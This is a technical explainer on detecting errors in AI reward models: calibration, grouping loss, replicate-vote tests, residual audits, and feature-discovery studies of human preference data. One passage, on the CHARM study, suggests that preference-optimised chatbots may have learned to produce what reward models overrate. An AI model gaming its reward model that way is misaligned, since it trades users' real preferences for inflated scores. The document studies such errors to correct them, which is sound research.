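If everyone misreads the instructions in the same way, both disagreement rates can be zero. Repeated votes are also a poor way to find a reward model's errors. If each annotator prefers a response with the right date 90 percent of the time, different people disagree on 18 percent of such comparisons, and each person disagrees with their own earlier vote just as often, so $\tau$ is zero. A reward model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones would still predict an even split, and finding that error requires comparing its predictions with the votes.

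## Does good calibration on held-out votes show that only noise remains?

Good calibration on held-out votes does not show that only noise remains. Calibration is the usual way to compare a reward model's predictions with the votes. Across the comparisons where a well-calibrated model predicts 70 percent for the first response, that response gets 70 percent of the votes. Because this check averages over many comparisons, errors in opposite directions cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated model can miss something that matters to most annotators.

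Suppose that in many comparisons the second response gives a date and the first does not. Half of the dates are wrong. When the date is wrong, 90 percent of annotators prefer the first response, and when it is right, they split evenly. A reward model that cannot distinguish right dates from wrong ones learns to predict a 70 percent preference for the first response in all of these comparisons. If each comparison has one vote, 70 percent of the votes go to the first response, and the model is perfectly calibrated.

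Its accuracy looks just as good. The model is right 70 percent of the time, and a predictor that knew every vote share would do no better. That predictor would be right 90 percent of the time on half of the comparisons and 50 percent on the others. Two annotators agree only 66 percent of the time. Yet the model's score gap is wrong in every comparison. The gap should be 2.20 when the date is wrong and 0 when it is right, but the model gives 0.85 in both cases. A language model trained on these scores would learn to leave out correct dates as readily as false ones.

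### What calibration measures leave out

A reliability diagram sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability and plots, for each bin, the fraction of votes that went to the first response against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

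$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar q_b\big|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ comparisons, $\bar y_b$ is the observed fraction of votes and $\bar q_b$ the average prediction.

Many preference datasets list the chosen response first, so every recorded vote goes to the first response and the diagram is uninformative. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain reward models are, therefore includes each comparison a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. This is the right correction, but it also shows that a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing between responses. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50 percent for every comparison, and exactly half of the doubled votes go each way, so its expected calibration error is zero.

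Proper scores do penalise such a model. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting the true probability. The log loss from the first section is one example, and the Brier score, $(y-q)^2$ with $y$ equal to 1 or 0, is another. Write $p$ for the vote share of a comparison and $c$ for the average vote share among all comparisons with the same prediction $q$. The average Brier score then has three parts:

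$$\mathbb{E}[(y-q)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{irreducible error}}.$$

Grouping loss is the error from giving the same prediction to comparisons with different vote shares. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that it is the only model error left when calibration is perfect. In the example, the vote shares are 0.2 above or below 0.7, so the grouping loss is their variance, 0.04.

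| Situation | Calibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares are 90 and 50 percent, model predicts 70 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| All shares are 70 percent, model predicts 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Shares are 90 and 50 percent, model predicts 80 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

A reliability diagram measures only the first part. The Brier score includes the other two, but with one vote per comparison it gives only their sum, so it does not distinguish the first two rows. Log loss doesn't either, since it is 0.61 in both rows, although a model that could check dates would lower it to 0.51 in the first.

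### Published calibration figures

Most of the recent calibration figures for reward models use benchmark labels rather than people's votes. *RewardUQ* trained reward models based on the open Qwen3 language models and found expected calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench. The smaller models mostly made predictions close to 50 percent, and their few confident predictions were slightly overconfident. The researchers kept only training settings whose calibration error on validation data was below 0.05, so these models had already been selected for calibration.

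In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on chatbot users' reactions in their follow-up messages. It reports a calibration error of 2.76 percent on another benchmark, RM-Bench, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM, an established model.

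A benchmark label marks one response as the right choice, and repeating the labeling would give the same answer every time, so the irreducible error is zero. If a model predicts 70 percent on every item in such a benchmark and is right 70 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.21 is all grouping loss. A model with enough information could avoid every one of those mistakes. Good calibration on a benchmark therefore cannot be evidence that the remaining errors are noise.

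*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question by using preference data. It plots reliability diagrams for reward models on two datasets, PKU and Skywork, before and after adjusting the outputs. On held-out data, the adjusted predictions lay closer to the diagonal for both datasets. These diagrams, too, compare predictions with single labels in each bin, so they do not show how much the vote shares vary within a bin.

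### Why recalibration helps a misspecified model pass

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to improve their calibration. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two constants, $a$ and $b$, and converts the score gap $g$ into the probability $\sigma(a g + b)$. Peng and colleagues fitted these constants on half of the benchmark data and measured the calibration error on the other half. Their 2.76 percent is therefore the error of the recalibrated model.

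Recalibration uses only the model's output, so two comparisons with the same score gap still have the same probability afterwards. In the third row of the table, the model predicts 80 percent where the average vote share is 70 percent. Recalibration lowers the prediction to 70 percent and removes the calibration error of 0.01, but it cannot change the grouping loss of 0.04, because the model still doesn't distinguish right dates from wrong ones. After recalibration, a good result on the diagram mostly confirms that the adjustment worked.

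This matters when someone treats the recalibrated output as the true vote share, as Liu and colleagues do for some of their datasets, arguing that it is a legitimate stand-in. They want to know how many of an annotator's votes a company must check to detect careless work. In their model, a careless annotator votes at random on some fraction of comparisons. If true preferences are close to even, random votes look much like attentive ones, so the company has to check many. Liu and colleagues conclude that three of their four datasets would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator.

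Suppose a company in the dates example wants to distinguish an annotator who pays attention to 80 percent of comparisons from one who always does, with the two error rates adding up to no more than 10 percent. By their formula, if every vote share is 70 percent, any test needs at least about 430 checks. If half the shares are 90 percent and half are 50, the minimum is about 110, because random voting can be detected with far fewer checks on the comparisons with wrong dates. A company using a perfectly calibrated model that predicts 70 percent for every comparison would calculate a minimum of 430 even when the correct figure was 110.

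### Four votes on each comparison

Several independent votes on the same comparison make the grouping loss visible. Let $s$ be the share of $n$ votes that went to the first response. If the model's prediction $q$ is correct, $s$ has variance $q(1-q)/n$, so the squared standardised residual

$$z^2 = \frac{(s-q)^2}{q(1-q)/n}$$

averages exactly 1.

If the true shares vary around $q$ with variance $V$, the variance of $s$ around $q$ is the average of $p(1-p)/n$, from sampling $n$ people, plus $V$, from differences between comparisons. With one vote each, the total in the example is $0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21$. The model's predicted variance is also $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the average $z^2$ is 1.00. With four votes, the total is $0.17/4 + 0.04 = 0.0825$ and the predicted variance is $0.21/4 = 0.0525$, so the average $z^2$ is 1.57.

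For any calibrated model and any group of comparisons with the same prediction, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{V}{q(1-q)}.$$

The second term is zero at $n = 1$, whatever the grouping loss. In the example, the whole expression equals 1.19 with two votes per comparison, 1.57 with four and 2.71 with ten. It grows because more votes reduce the sampling error but not the differences between comparisons.

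The excess is also visible in the vote counts themselves:

| Votes for the first response | $z^2$ | Frequency if all shares are 70% | Frequency if shares are 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.71 | 24.0% | 35.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05 | 41.2% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.76 | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 3.86 | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| 0 of 4 | 9.33 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In both columns, 70 percent of all votes go to the first response. But when the shares differ, lopsided results in either direction are more common, and the result closest to the prediction is much rarer.

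This is a version of the classical lack-of-fit test with replicates. In ordinary regression, a researcher can estimate the noise from how much repeated measurements at the same input differ, without trusting the fitted curve. The test then checks whether the averages at each input lie further from the curve than that noise would explain. In the example, the spread of votes within comparisons gives a variance of 0.17, and the distance of the averages from the prediction, multiplied by four to put it on the same scale, gives 0.33. Their ratio is 1.94, where a correct model would give about 1. Votes allow a shortcut, because the variance of an either-or outcome follows from its probability. Dividing 0.33 by the model's own variance of 0.21 gives the 1.57, and adding up $z^2$ over all comparisons gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic. Neither version works with one vote per comparison, because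 there are no repeated votes to compare.

The test needs far fewer votes than sorting individual comparisons. With 200 comparisons and four votes on each, the average $z^2$ for a correct model that predicts 70 percent has a standard error of about 0.09, so an average of 1.57 would stand out. Very confident predictions are harder to handle because a single dissenting vote can produce a very large $z^2$. If the model predicts 99 percent and one of four voters dissents, the $z^2$ for that comparison is about 23. A developer can allow for this by simulating votes from the model's own predictions many times and checking how often the simulated average exceeds the real one.

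Ordinary miscalibration also raises the average $z^2$. If every true share is 70 percent and the model predicts 80 percent, the average with four votes is 1.56, almost the same as in the dates example. Recalibration distinguishes the two cases, because it lowers the overconfident model's average to 1.00 but leaves the average at 1.57 for the model that can't check dates.

### Splits between annotators and other blind spots

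An average $z^2$ of 1.00 would be evidence that the model predicts the right vote shares, but it would not show whether an even split comes from indifferent annotators or from two groups with firm, opposing opinions. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to predict how people's judgements divide, proves that the two cases give the same result if each vote comes from a new, randomly drawn annotator. With $m$ votes, the observed share has variance $p(1-p)/m$ even if every annotator has a fixed opinion. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who voted, or repeat votes by one person.

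The result depends on drawing the voters at random for each comparison. MultiPref, a public dataset with four votes on most comparisons, does not meet this condition. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two votes on each comparison come from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Suppose that on every comparison 90 percent of crowdworkers and 50 percent of experts prefer the first response. A model that predicts 70 percent is then right about the combined group. But the number of voters from each group is fixed, so the observed share varies less than it would with four random draws. Its variance is $0.17/4 = 0.0425$ instead of 0.0525, and the average $z^2$ is 0.81. A difference between the groups can thus hide a real lack of fit. Testing crowdworkers and experts separately avoids the problem but leaves only two votes per comparison in each group.

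Other procedures raise the average $z^2$. If all four voters see the responses in the same order and tend to pick the one on the left, their votes on a comparison shift together, and the average exceeds 1 even when the model has used everything in the text. Randomizing the order separately for each voter removes that excess. Discarding contested comparisons, or keeping only the votes closest to one another as HelpSteer3-Preference did, makes votes look more lopsided than they were, so the developer needs the raw votes for this test.

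An excess also doesn't show why the model has the wrong shares. A reward model that could learn to recognise false dates but saw too few of them in training (estimation error) would produce the same 1.57 as one that could never learn to recognise them (misspecification). One way to tell which is the cause is to train the same type of model on increasing amounts of data and repeat the test on the same votes. An excess that keeps shrinking towards zero suggests estimation error, while one that levels off suggests misspecification. However, the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues showed that the error of a misspecified model can also fall for a long time before it levels off.

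### Predicting a second person's vote

Four votes per comparison are expensive, but two are enough to measure grouping loss. Among comparisons with the same prediction, the covariance between two people's votes equals the variance of the true shares. In the example, where the true share is 90 percent for half the comparisons and 50 percent for the rest, both votes go to the first response in $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53$ percent of cases. If every share were 70 percent, this would happen in 49 percent. The difference, 0.04, is the grouping loss.

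Foglia and colleagues build this idea into the model itself. They extend Johnson and colleagues' (2024) classification method to numerical measurements, training a model to predict one outcome from the input, then a second, independent outcome from the input and the first outcome. For a reward model, this would mean predicting one annotator's vote, then using that vote as an extra input to predict another's.

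If a model already predicts the true vote share, seeing the first vote shouldn't change its prediction for the second. The model that can't check dates should change its prediction, because a vote for the first response makes it more likely that the date is wrong. Its prediction for the second vote should rise from 70 to 76 percent after such a vote and fall to 57 percent after a vote the other way. Foglia and colleagues prove that, if the model is calibrated on pairs of votes, the covariance it predicts between them equals the grouping loss.

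This gives the developer an estimate for new comparisons that have no votes, since the model can supply its own first answer. The estimate still applies to a group. It can show that some comparisons given 70 percent must have quite different vote shares, but not which ones, because a model that could tell them apart would already give them different predictions.

The two votes in the training data must be independent. Foglia and colleagues prove that the method fails if a developer with one vote per comparison uses it twice. The model learns that the second vote always repeats the first, so the covariance comes out as 0.21, which is the total variance and again combines noise with grouping loss. Two votes by the same annotator would also be misleading, because they share that person's tastes. Foglia and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on physical measurements, including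 some from a wind tunnel, where repeating an experiment is routine. Human votes would be harder, because annotators may influence each other or belong to different populations.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises the approach to any number of votes. In its example, a model estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would disagree about it, or it may be clear to any doctor while the model can't tell clear positive cases from clear negative ones. With one label per scan, both situations produce an even mixture of labels. With labels from two doctors per scan, the ambiguous scans give all four combinations of opinions equally often, and the clear scans never produce a disagreement.

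They solve this with a model that predicts a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. In the dates example, it would predict an even chance that the vote share is 90 percent or 50 percent. The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all comparisons given that prediction, half have a share of 90 percent and half have 50 percent. Ordinary calibration requires only that the average share be 70 percent.

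Higher-order calibration guarantees that the model's noise estimate is correct on average within each group of comparisons that receive the same prediction. In the example, the estimated noise would be 0.51 of the total log loss of 0.61, and the remaining 0.10 would come from the model's uncertainty about the vote shares. The guarantee holds however the vote shares arise, even if the type of model is wrong. The noise on any one comparison may still be higher or lower than the estimate.

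Checking the guarantee requires several labels per item, because nobody observes a vote share directly. With $k$ independent labels, a developer can check a weaker version by comparing predicted and observed label counts, much as in the table of four-vote results above. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the weaker version approaches the full guarantee at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$, and that $k$ labels are enough to estimate the first $k$ moments of the mixture. Two labels give the mean and variance, which are all the Brier score's version of the split requires.

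Two labels per comparison are not enough to determine the accuracy ceiling. Suppose that 80 percent of the comparisons had a vote share of 80 percent and the rest had a share of 30 percent. The mean would again be 0.7 and the variance 0.04, so pairs of votes would have the same distribution as in the dates example. But the accuracy ceiling would be 78 percent instead of 70. A model with 70 percent accuracy could not improve its accuracy in the dates example, but here it could avoid more than a quarter of its errors. A third vote would begin to separate the two cases, since all three votes would go to the second response in 6.3 percent of comparisons in the dates example and in 7.5 percent here. The total rate of unanimity would be 49 percent in both, so the developer has to use the model's prediction to count unanimous votes for each response separately.

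A developer can train a new model on such sets of labels, or group comparisons by an existing model's predictions and estimate the mixture within each group. Ahdritz and colleagues demonstrated their method on image classification. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with $k$.

Their definition also provides a test for ensembles, which are sets of reward models that differ in features such as their random starting points. Developers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a measure of model uncertainty. But if no member can check dates, all of them may predict 70 percent, and their agreement makes the remaining error look like noise. The confidence bounds in *RewardUQ* have the same weakness. Its measure penalises bounds only if the average outcome in a bin falls outside them. Bounds of 65 and 75 percent would therefore get a perfect result in the dates example, although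 every true share lies outside them.

### Ensembles that reproduce the split of votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use ensembles for a different purpose. Each reward function in their ensemble stands for one consistent viewpoint and simply favours one response or the other. If 70 percent of annotators prefer the first response, then reward functions with 70 percent of the total weight should favour it. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error as

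$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the weight of the reward functions that favour the first response.

Pairwise calibration is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it checks the prediction against the vote share on each comparison, so grouping loss counts as error. An ensemble that put 70 percent of its weight on the first response in every comparison of the dates example would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense but would have a pairwise calibration error of 0.04. An error of zero would mean that nothing more in the text could improve the predicted shares.

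Measuring this error is difficult because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true share. Halpern and colleagues prove that using observed shares adds a constant to the expected error, however good the ensemble is. With four votes in the dates example, the constant is 0.0425, so a perfect ensemble would show an error of 0.0425 and the one that can't check dates would show 0.0825. The constant doesn't matter when comparing ensembles on the same data, but a developer who wants to know how much error remains has to subtract it. The developer can estimate it by averaging $s(1-s)/(n-1)$ over the comparisons, where $s$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of votes.

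Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can always achieve an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions. Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so they add one reward model at a time. They train the first on the observed vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, and they readjust all the weights after each addition.

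The experiments tested ensembles of up to eight models, each based on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on four datasets. Three of the datasets contain human votes.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average votes per comparison | Average share on the majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |
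| PersonalLLM (scores from models) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |

On new prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than any single reward function that only picks a winner could achieve. Most of the improvement came from the first six models. The members also ranked responses differently, though they differed least on the Reddit summaries.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds because the baseline only picks winners, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities. In the dates example, always picking the more popular response has an error of 0.13 against the true shares, while the single reward model that predicts 70 percent throughout has an error of 0.04. The results show that a few reward functions can express disagreement that one winner-picking function can't, but not whether an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one well-trained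 Bradley–Terry model.

The MultiPref figure is also a reason to be careful with the data. If four annotators tossed coins, an average of 68.8 percent of their votes would fall on the majority side, more than the 63 percent in the table. Independent either-or votes can't produce a lower average than coin tosses, so the figure probably reflects how the researchers handled ties or selected comparisons. Applying the four-vote test to such data without correcting for this could make an effect of preprocessing look like a good fit.

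Even an ensemble with no pairwise calibration error would not reveal the annotators' actual viewpoints, because vote shares alone cannot identify them. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any mixture that fits those shares.

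## Can the reward model's errors be predicted?

The reward model's errors can often be predicted, and one vote per comparison is enough to show it. The reward model in the dates example passed its calibration check because that check groups comparisons by the model's own prediction. Grouping the same comparisons by whether the second response's date is wrong gives an average residual (the vote minus the predicted probability) of +0.2 for wrong dates and −0.2 for right ones. Noise, as defined here, does not depend on any recordable feature, so if a feature reliably predicts the residuals, they are not just noise.

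### The residual test

1. Take comparisons that played no part in training or tuning the reward model, put each pair of responses in random order, and compute the residuals. Residuals on training comparisons are too small, because the model has partly memorised those votes.
2. Record features of each comparison, such as the difference in length, which response uses lists, which one refuses the request, and which one appeared on the left of the screen. Topic needs different treatment. In random order, no topic can favour the first response, so topic has to enter in combination with something else, such as extra length in answers to mathematics questions.
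3. On half of the comparisons, fit a second model, the auditor, that predicts the residuals from these features.
4. On the other half, multiply the auditor's prediction by the actual residual and average the products. If the errors are unpredictable, the average should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle the residuals among the comparisons and repeat the last two steps many times, to see how large an average chance alone produces.

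The two halves should share no prompts, and preferably no annotators, or the auditor may succeed by recognising them.

The test works because a correct prediction leaves nothing for the text to explain. If $q$ equals the true vote share for every comparison $x$, then for any function $c$ of the text,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(y-q)\big] = 0.$$

In the dates example, if $c$ is +1 for a wrong date and −1 for a right one, the average is 0.2. Single votes have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so with 100 comparisons the standard error is about 0.046 and the average is more than four standard errors from zero. This test needs only one vote per comparison, whereas the replicate-vote test needs several. However, somebody has to think of checking dates, while the replicate-vote test can be run without knowing what the model has missed.

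Smaller effects take more data to detect. An average effect of 0.02 would need about 4,100 comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent level. It would explain only 0.2 percent of the variance in the residuals, compared with 19 percent in the dates example, so an auditor who gets a tiny $R^2$ may still have found a real effect.

It is better to shuffle only among comparisons with similar predictions, because residuals vary widely when the model predicts 50 percent and hardly at all when it predicts 99 percent. This also stops a feature from appearing to predict errors merely because it correlates with overconfidence.

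Testing each feature separately, instead of testing the auditor as a whole, requires many tests and so raises the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features and a 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.16 percent here. This is strict, so a developer who is only looking for leads might prefer to use a looser threshold and then check the leads on a new sample.

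### Auditing with a flexible model

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed much the same procedure to find groups of people for whom a classifier is systematically wrong. A predictor is multiaccurate if the average above stays below a small tolerance for every $c$ in a chosen class of functions. As the auditor, they train a simple learning algorithm, either ridge regression or a decision tree, on the residuals. When it finds a pattern, they correct the predictions and audit again. The theoretical version uses fresh data each round. They warn that an expressive auditor will eventually fit noise in the validation data.

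In their test on classifying faces by gender, auditing worked better with an image representation from a separately trained network than with the classifier's own internal representation. This matters for reward models because, if a reward model's internal state is the same for right and wrong dates, an auditor that uses only that state cannot find the error either.

Statisticians also check models by trying to predict their errors. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015) proposed predicting a regression's residuals with a flexible method such as a random forest, and noted that different methods will detect different faults. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to logistic regression and related models. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) compared a residual-prediction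 test with a calibration test on identical simulated datasets in which the model lacked a squared term. At two strengths of that term, the residual-prediction test detected the fault in 71 and 100 percent of datasets, while the calibration test detected it in 5.5 to 9 percent, barely above its false-alarm rate. When the missing term was cubic, the two tests detected the fault at about the same rate.

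Predicting the signed residual is safer for reward models than predicting *whether* the model will be wrong, because many of their predictions are close to 50 percent. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two tasks are closely linked. A prediction of 70 percent implies an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. If someone can forecast a model's losses more accurately than these implied values do, some function of the inputs must also predict its residuals, and nearly the reverse holds as well. The exception is at 50 percent, where the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the vote goes. If a reward model predicted 50 percent for comparisons with true shares of 90 and 10 percent, forecasting its losses would not reveal the errors, but its signed residuals would average +0.4 and −0.4.

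### Errors that follow known features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features chosen in advance as suspected sources of error: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

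The models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. That figure alone is weak evidence of misspecification, because if 60 percent of people favour one response, even a perfect predictor will conflict with 35 percent of three-person majorities. The direction of the conflicts is better evidence. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Random votes would weaken a correlation but would not reverse it.

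The reward models' training data already contained these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, structured responses won 65.5 percent of the time against unstructured ones, and responses with jargon won 54.4 percent of the time against those without it. Fine-tuning the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response loses lowered the conflict rate to 32.5 percent. It also roughly halved the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Fine-tuning could therefore correct at least part of these models' error.

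Errors can also depend on which language model wrote the response. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Arena ratings to calculate how often one chatbot should beat another, and compared that with the win rate implied by reward-model scores on 805 prompts. This averages the residuals for each pair of chatbots, so errors on individual responses largely cancel out. Scores and ratings mostly agreed, but some chatbots got much higher scores than their ratings justified. These chatbots had all undergone preference optimisation, so they may have learned to produce what reward models overrate. However, Arena's users had judged responses to different prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

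### What's In My Human Feedback?

These studies tested features that someone already suspected. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for features automatically, in three steps.

They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for any one pair. Because the autoencoder is not trained on the votes, its features describe how the responses differ, whether or not those differences affect which response people prefer.

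Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a phrase. Another language model applies that description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the resulting values correlate significantly with the feature's actual values after a Bonferroni correction. About 20 of the 32 features pass in a typical dataset.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the votes, holding the difference in length constant.

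Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random comparison the first response won than to a random one it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table below gives their results for five of the datasets. The last column is the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the 32 features achieve.

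| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Fine-tuned reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's data | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

So a short list of nameable features accounts for much of a reward model's ability to predict preferences, though far less on Anthropic's data than on Arena. The next table shows some of the main preferences, measured as the change in predicted win rate when a response has the feature.

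| Dataset | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19%) | Refusing the request (−31%) |
| PRISM | Substantive information about abortion (+11%), neutral tone (+9%) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14%) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps over advice on mindset (+17%) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34%) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10%), informal language (+7%) | – |
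| Anthropic's data | Direct advice over clarifying questions (+7%) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14%), going along with violent or illegal requests (−14%) |

People generally preferred direct answers and structured formatting, but other preferences reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in Anthropic's data. If a reward model is trained on a mixture of these datasets, its errors may therefore depend on where a comparison came from, unless it can infer the source from the text.

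The fine-tuned model that Movva and colleagues call an oracle is itself a reward model, with three billion parameters, so its AUC is only a lower bound on how predictable the votes are, and the 67 percent isn't completeness in the earlier sense. The 32 features nearly match its AUC on Arena, perhaps because little else is predictable there, or because the features and the model miss the same things. An AUC of 0.716 usually corresponds to an accuracy of about 66 percent, while Arena's own reward model reached 74 percent on everyday requests. The 74 percent was measured on different comparisons, all with clear winners, but the gap is a reason to doubt that 0.716 is the limit.

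The regressions also explain votes rather than any particular reward model's errors. A preference for lists may already be part of its scores. To find what is left over, a developer can add the features $z$ to the model's own score gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \beta^\top z\big).$$

If the reward model has used the features correctly, the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero. At $\beta = 0$ the slope of the log-likelihood is the sum of $z\,(y-q)$ over the comparisons, so testing whether $\beta$ is zero repeats the residual test in a form that ordinary regression software can run.

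*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, in which a language model proposes principles that would explain individual votes, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters similar principles, keeps one from each cluster, tests how well each reproduces the votes, and retains the best. On 5,115 Arena comparisons, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97 percent and matched 57.1 percent of those votes, a weak preference but about ten standard errors from an even split. On 648 comparisons from another dataset, AlpacaEval, the same principle matched 52.2 percent, which could be chance. The paper stresses that a principle may fit the votes without being the annotators' reason for them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well.

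Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Their method produced 43 significant features out of 50, and the older method produced 28. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 of their features and 21 of the older method's remained significant, so each method had missed things that the other found.

### Why the largest errors are a poor guide

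Reading the comparisons that the reward model got most wrong can also reveal missing features, but those are mostly annotators' slips. If a correct model predicts 95 percent on 10,000 comparisons, about 500 votes will go against the prediction, each with a residual of −0.95. In the dates example, no vote has a residual larger than 0.7 in size, although the model is wrong about every comparison there.

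Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, suggest comparing the simple model with a flexible one instead of with the data. In the dates example, as the breakdown of the Brier score showed, only 0.04 of the average squared residual of 0.21 is the model's own error. Now train a more flexible model and call its prediction $\tilde q$. The "smoothed" residual is $\tilde q - q$, and

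$$\mathbb{E}[(\tilde q-q)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(p-q)(\tilde q-p)] + \mathbb{E}[(\tilde q-p)^2].$$

If the flexible model is off by 10 percentage points at random, the middle term is zero and the last term is 0.01, so four fifths of the smoothed residual is real error.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The simple model added up a value for each person or animal, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The flexible model was a neural network. The simple model's largest raw error was on a dilemma with four humans on one side and a dog and three cats on the other, in which 99.4 percent of 649 people apparently chose to kill the humans. The simple model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11 and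 26 percent. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but chance could not produce so large a gap in 649 independent answers, so a fault in the data seems more likely. Neither explanation is a reason to change the model.

The largest smoothed errors were more useful because they showed that the simple model often saved an animal over a human who was crossing illegally. Adding a rule that favours humans over animals, and repeating the process over four rounds, raised accuracy from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's. The researchers then tested patterns they had found this way in three new experiments. All 18 tests of whether people protect criminals less than other humans were significant. Three of the four predicted effects concerning children who cross illegally appeared, and all four appeared in the third experiment. Testing on new data matters because a search through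 thousands of dilemmas will turn up some patterns by chance.

For reward models, the flexible model could be a larger reward model trained on more votes. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses a general model of human behaviour, trained on many psychology experiments, for the same purpose. But, as with ensembles, if the larger model can't check dates either, it may reveal nothing, because every smoothed residual will be zero. Agrawal and colleagues prefer smoothed residuals when the last two terms of the equation add up to less than the noise, and that condition would still be met. In practice they start trusting the network once it outperforms the simple model, which at least shows that it has learned something new.

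### Misspecification or too little training?

To separate misspecification from estimation error, a developer can again retrain the model on increasing amounts of data, this time tracking one error. If the weighted average residual for dates falls from 0.20 after 50,000 votes to 0.14 after 100,000 and 0.10 after 200,000, the model is learning to use the dates. The overall loss is less informative because it may keep falling as the model improves on other things.

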